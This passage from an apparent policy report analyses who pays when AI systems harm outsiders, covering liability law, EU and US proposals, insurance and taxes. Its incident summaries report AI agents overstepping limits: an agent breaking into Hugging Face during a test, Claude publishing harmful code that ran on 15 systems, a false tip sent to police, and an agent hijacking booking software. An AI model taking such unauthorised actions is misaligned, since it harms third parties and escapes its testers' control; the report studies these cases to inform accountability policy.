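When a test needs a real target, the tester can ask for consent. A company that agrees to an attack can back up its data, keep staff on duty and stop the test if necessary. The security company Sophos points out that permission to attack one target doesn't limit where an agent goes. In one of Anthropic's tests, harmful code that Claude published ran on 15 systems without their owners' consent. So testers also need barriers that protect everyone else.

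### Telling the victims and paying them

Testers varied widely in how quickly they noticed. The gap in the table is the time from the first known action on the outsider's system to when the tester first noticed.

| Case | First action in 2026 | Notice from the tester | Gap | Whether the outsider had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | By 21 July | About 10 days | Yes |
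| Anthropic's security tests | April | 27 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | The two organisations it reached had not |
| AISI and the software project | 25 July at the earliest | By early August | Under two weeks | The maintainer had refused the code |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days | No |

Most of the delay at OpenAI and in Anthropic's security tests came before the tester noticed anything. Once Anthropic had identified the three organisations, it took three days to contact them. A rule requiring notice within, say, 72 hours of discovery would therefore have changed little in those cases unless it also required testers to monitor their agents during the tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in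 the breach, so the law may not require even that notice.

Having to compensate outsiders would give testers a direct reason to prevent these incidents. A tester could promise in advance to pay an outsider's documented costs, such as staff time and forensic work, whether or not the tester had been careless. With such a promise, Hugging Face would not have had to negotiate with a much larger company whose products it might want to use.

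The promise could also discourage testers from looking for past incidents. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's tests reached had not noticed the intrusions, so a company that kept quiet might never have had to pay. Charging testers much more for hidden incidents than for reported ones would help, provided outside auditors could read the test records.

Compensation works best when victims can document large financial losses. A volunteer who spends an evening rejecting malicious code has no bills to show, and a fixed payment would be simpler than requiring proof of loss. The Philadelphia police had almost no costs they could bill for, so a duty to pay those costs would have given Anthropic little reason to prevent the false tip. Blocking the model from submitting forms on live websites would have prevented it.

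## Liability law, insurance and lobbying over who pays

Unless a company has voluntarily promised to compensate outsiders, anyone its AI system injures has to rely on the law. A developer about to release a system has to guess what the law might make it pay, and that guess largely determines *s*, the developer's share of the harm in the release model. Companies can also try to lower *s* through contracts and lobbying.

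### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which strict liability does not require. To judge this, US courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. By that test, a developer would be negligent if it skipped a $30m precaution that would prevent $50m of expected harm.

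US courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to some defective products. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will extend it to AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports his view that plaintiffs would instead have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its AI. Negligence is difficult to show while the industry has few settled safety practices to compare a company with. Calo adds that negligence claims have pushed companies to improve computer security and could do the same for AI.

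Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wants Congress to adopt strict liability. He told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices already offer some accountability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Criminal hacking law is a weaker option because prosecutors may have to prove intent, and they would struggle to show that a developer intended an attack its agent began without instructions.

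Some plaintiffs argue that a chatbot is a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a US court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. In that ruling, the court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

### Proof of causation

Under either rule, the injured person still has to connect the harm to the developer. Some lawyers think AI is too unpredictable for that, but *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes this. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If a driverless car runs a red light, it is clear that something went wrong, even without inspecting the car's software.

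Her example works because everyone knows what a careful driver does at a red light, but courts have no such standard for how a chatbot should respond to a man who thinks his mother is spying on him.

Often several companies are involved in a harm. Axios describes an Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class. His AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him somebody else's place. The person who lost it could blame the user, the business that built the agent, the company that hosted it or the developer that trained the model. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that others whose choices contributed should bear a share.

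Each of these difficulties lowers *s*. If only half of the victims can prove their case, a developer that owes them full compensation expects to pay for half of the harm. If half of those who can prove their case never sue, it expects to pay for a quarter.

### Contracts that shift the cost

Terms of service can further reduce what an AI company pays. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. They also required private arbitration for most disputes. Courts don't always enforce such caps, especially after a death or injury, and the terms don't bind third parties, who never agreed to them.

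A developer can still use contracts to pass on what it owes third parties. Many business contracts contain an indemnity, in which the customer promises to cover claims against the supplier. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, and the developer has to pay her $2m in damages. With an indemnity, the clinic may have to reimburse the developer, even though it had no say in how the model was trained.

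The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has drafted a model state law to prevent this. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The draft would also cancel contracts that make others indemnify the developer, and ban forced arbitration and liability waivers. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury. Strict liability would apply only to catastrophes, so it would have done little for the clinic's patient.

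### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

No legal rule can make a company pay money it doesn't have. Suppose the invented developer has $1bn in assets, its release causes the $5bn disaster and a court holds it fully liable. The company goes bankrupt and the victims get $1bn, so *s* is $1bn divided by $5bn, or 20%. If the victims have only an even chance of winning, *s* falls to 10%.

The table combines the two legal rules with two levels of assets. As before, the developer gains $50m from a release that has a 2% chance of disaster, and a $30m precaution would halve that chance. The table assumes that courts make no mistakes and that a developer that takes the precaution is not negligent.

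| Rule | Developer's assets | Expected result without the precaution | Expected result with the precaution | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5bn or more | −$50m | +$20m | Release with the precaution |
| Strict liability | $5bn or more | −$50m | −$30m | Don't release |
| Negligence | $1bn | +$30m | +$20m | Release without the precaution |
| Strict liability | $1bn | +$30m | +$10m | Release without the precaution |

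When the developer can pay in full, negligence gives it a stronger reason to take the precaution, because doing so frees it from liability. Under strict liability it would still expect to pay $50m. Which rule is better depends on how much other people gain from the release. If they gain $80m, strict liability stops a release with a net benefit of $50m, but if they gain less than $30m, it is right to stop the release because the total costs exceed the benefits.

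In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over strict liability, in large part because negligence takes better account of benefits to other people, and also because it suits a technology with so many uses. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research group, defends strict liability against the charge that it would inhibit innovation, arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good answer when the developer collects most of the value it creates, but the developer in the invented example collects only $50m of the $130m it creates.

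The developer skips the precaution under both rules if it has only $1bn in assets. The biggest developers have far more than that, but the worst harms are also far larger. If each life is valued at $10m, a little below the figures US government agencies use, a million deaths would be a loss of $10tn, and a company that could pay $100bn would cover 1% of it.

### The law in the European Union

A new EU Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026 and covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely and the technology makes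 proving it excessively difficult.

The directive protects third parties as well as customers, and a company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and personal data. Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

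Several of the harms in this report would fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not recover the cost of a break-in. A model that escapes during testing would not be covered because it isn't yet on the market. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves, which would exclude many patients who missed extra care because of a biased score.

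The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims by making it easier to sue a careless company under national law. Courts could have presumed that the company's fault had led to the AI system's output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used the directive. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate, including over harm during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt.

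### Proposals in the US Congress

The US has no federal law on who pays when an AI system injures someone, so state law decides most cases. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would change that by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such a rule closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not intend the attack and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

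Two Democrats and one Republican sponsor the draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced their outline in November, emphasised civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models and states' freedom to adopt stronger rules. Civil penalties can deter a company, but they normally go to the government, so victims need a separate right to compensation.

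Other proposals differ mainly in how badly a company must behave before it has to pay. House Democrat Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He introduced it with Democrat Chris Murphy, and it provides for criminal as well as civil liability over hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

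Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known and serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Anthropic wrongly believed that its security tests were offline, which looks careless but probably wasn't reckless. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break the rules, and the staff let the test continue, so a recklessness claim against OpenAI would be stronger, though still far from certain to succeed.

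The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI developers. They could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken promise about the product, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Act would also cover businesses that substantially alter or misuse a system. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had been working on another draft, which includes a duty of care for AI companies but would override state AI laws.

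### The states' action against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster than Congress. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of them asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). In early August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve evidence about the break-in (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Such a demand prevents a company from deleting messages that might later show what it knew.

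State attorneys general then began to subpoena OpenAI, legally obliging it to hand over evidence. Alabama's attorney general issued the first subpoena later in August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general disclosed one on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware followed, a year after it had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

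California then sued OpenAI, as the Associated Press reported on 16 November in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A state can afford to investigate a harm that is too small or too widely spread for any victim to sue over. It can also ask a judge to make a company change how it tests its models, which would protect organisations that no agent has reached yet. But changes to OpenAI's testing would not reimburse Hugging Face for its response.

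### The nonprofits' attempt to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models.

The advocacy groups suing AI companies rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to halt unlawful or unfair business practices. That law doesn't provide for damages, so the suit can't compensate anyone. The groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California defines a public nuisance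 in similar terms.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and an attempt to hack a university's digital library, alongside the companies' own predictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs argue coherently that if a harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, a court has to prevent it.

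But the case has serious weaknesses. Since 2004, private plaintiffs using this law have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to address the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so a judge may accept theirs. But they will have to separate the diverted resources from what they spent on the lawsuit, and link the diversion to each company's conduct.

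The order they want also goes far beyond the incidents, since a judge could make OpenAI and Anthropic isolate their tests properly without stopping Meta from training a model. Executives' fears about future systems are weak evidence that any particular model breaks the law today. An order against five companies would leave all other developers, including those abroad, free to continue. Many judges would also consider a freeze this broad a matter for Congress. The companies had not responded when the Associated Press published its report.

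### What companies have asked lawmakers for

OpenAI told Roll Call that it wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Earlier in 2026, Wired reported that the company backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn in property damage. A developer would be protected if it had published safety, security and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

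A developer that publishes its reports and is careless but not reckless would therefore owe nothing for a critical harm. It could be liable for 99 serious injuries but not for 100, so *s* would fall to zero for the most severe harms.

Some protection from lawsuits could be worth granting in return for openness, because a company with less to fear from them has less reason to hide its problems. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a stick and immunity a carrot that a legislature can offer to companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. But a developer could meet the Illinois bill's publishing condition with a report that describes inadequate safeguards. A better bargain would grant protection only if an independent auditor found the safeguards adequate, and would still make the company pay for part of the harm.

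The most disputed provisions of Anthropic's leaked federal proposal, which Politico published in October 2026, concern who can stop a dangerous model before it causes harm. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the US Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or of outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. The threatened harm would have to exceed $1bn in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

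The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would override some state laws on advanced AI and prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

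Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A company can legitimately want a judge involved, since a government with unlimited power to block models could use it against firms it dislikes. That doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the Commerce Department should never be able to set standards for them. Anthropic later said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also credits the draft with useful rules on security and on models that escape containment.

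### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurance could increase the money available to victims, but some insurers don't want the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

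Insurers can predict their costs when accidents happen independently. If an insurer covers 10,000 clinics and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, it can expect about 100 claims. But if all the clinics use the same AI model, one faulty update could produce 10,000 claims in a week. Insurers also have little past data for estimating how likely such an update is.

Anthropic warned investors in its November share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". The nonprofits' complaint quotes this warning, which shows that Anthropic knows its liability insurance might leave most victims unpaid. The warning isn't a forecast that such an incident will happen, because companies have to list such risks for investors.

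Insurance exclusions can make businesses more careful about using AI. A hospital that can't insure its chatbot may demand stronger guarantees from the developer or decide not to use it. But third parties can't bargain with the developer, and if an uninsured business injures them, it may be unable to compensate them.

### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay for risks too large to insure when they cause smaller accidents. His article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, cited by Ramakrishnan, combines strict liability with punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous behaviour, but Weil would also allow them when an accident shows that the developer had risked something much worse.

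In the invented release, a developer with $1bn in assets leaves $4bn of a $5bn disaster unpaid. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, the developer can ignore $80m of expected harm. Suppose the release also has a 20% chance of a minor accident that has the same cause and does $10m of damage. To charge the developer for the missing $80m, a court would have to add $400m in punitive damages to the award for each minor accident. The developer could pay that, and it would then face the full expected cost of its decision.

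An award of that size would be 40 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional. At nine times, the award would be $90m, and the developer would expect to pay only $18m of the $80m. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts dispute such chances even with full access to a model. Some disasters may happen without any minor accidents first.

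### Compulsory insurance and taxes

Governments could instead require developers to hold enough insurance to pay for a disaster. Most countries require drivers to have insurance, and the US requires it of nuclear power station operators, who each buy about $500m of cover and share the cost of a larger accident. If the developer in our example needed $5bn of cover, an insurer would have to charge about $100m, or $50m if the developer took the precaution.

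Compulsory insurance solves the problem of limited assets, but the result still depends on the legal rule. The developer would not release under strict liability, while under negligence it would take the precaution, provided the insurer checked that it had. An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge both the same, so the premium gives neither a reason to spend $30m on the precaution. If no insurer will sell $5bn of cover, the requirement amounts to a ban. A government could require less cover, but the developer could then ignore any harm above that amount.

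*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, also treats checking as the main obstacle. In its model, the cost of having AI do a task falls rapidly, while the cost of having people verify the result does not. A company that uses unverified work keeps the savings while others bear some of the hidden risk, so companies deploy more AI than they would if they bore the whole cost. In the model, businesses that can verify or insure AI's work also become more valuable. Stricter liability would encourage such businesses only if people could later trace harm to work that nobody had checked.

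A government can collect a tax even when no victim can prove a claim, but a flat tax doesn't reward precautions. Suppose the government charged the hypothetical developer $40m for the release, with or without the precaution, and the developer expected no lawsuits. It would earn $10m without the precaution and lose $20m with it, so it would release the riskier version. A tax on computing power or revenue has the same problem unless the rate is lower for safer systems, and developers would look for ways to reduce the amount the tax office measured.

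A tax equal to the expected harm would give the developer a reason to be careful. But an official who could estimate that harm accurately would probably know enough to require the precaution directly. Taxes are more useful for funding compensation, which could help people injured by a bankrupt company or by an AI agent that nobody can identify.

### How liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, but he doesn't think lawsuits alone can govern advanced AI. He calls relying only on them "in certain respects perverse", because the fear of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these dangers, because few outsiders can study the most powerful models.

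Suppose a release has a 10% chance of doing $100m of harm, and a jury would find the developer negligent 30% of the time. If the developer runs a test and keeps a worrying report, the chance of a negligence finding rises to 80%. The report therefore adds $5m to the developer's expected damages. A test that leads to a cheap fix may still be worth running, but one that finds a problem the company can't easily solve weakens its position in court. The nonprofits' complaint, which quotes the companies' own warnings against them, gives executives a similar reason to keep quiet.

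Courts could reduce this problem by making a developer's internal records less important. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the plaintiff should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Hugging Face could then rely largely on the break-in itself. He would also let people sue in such cases for financial or emotional harm, which negligence law often excludes. These changes would make it easier for victims to get compensation, but they would not give a developer a reason to publicly disclose a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

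Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credible, neutral experts to check before release that developers are investigating risks properly. An article in Lawfare gives liability a supporting role even after strong regulation is in place. According to LawAI's commentary, liability would still be needed because a developer that only has to satisfy a regulator may focus on meeting the listed requirements, while one that has to pay for accidents has a reason to look for dangers the rules left out.

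Inspectors can demand tests that a developer would prefer not to run. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.
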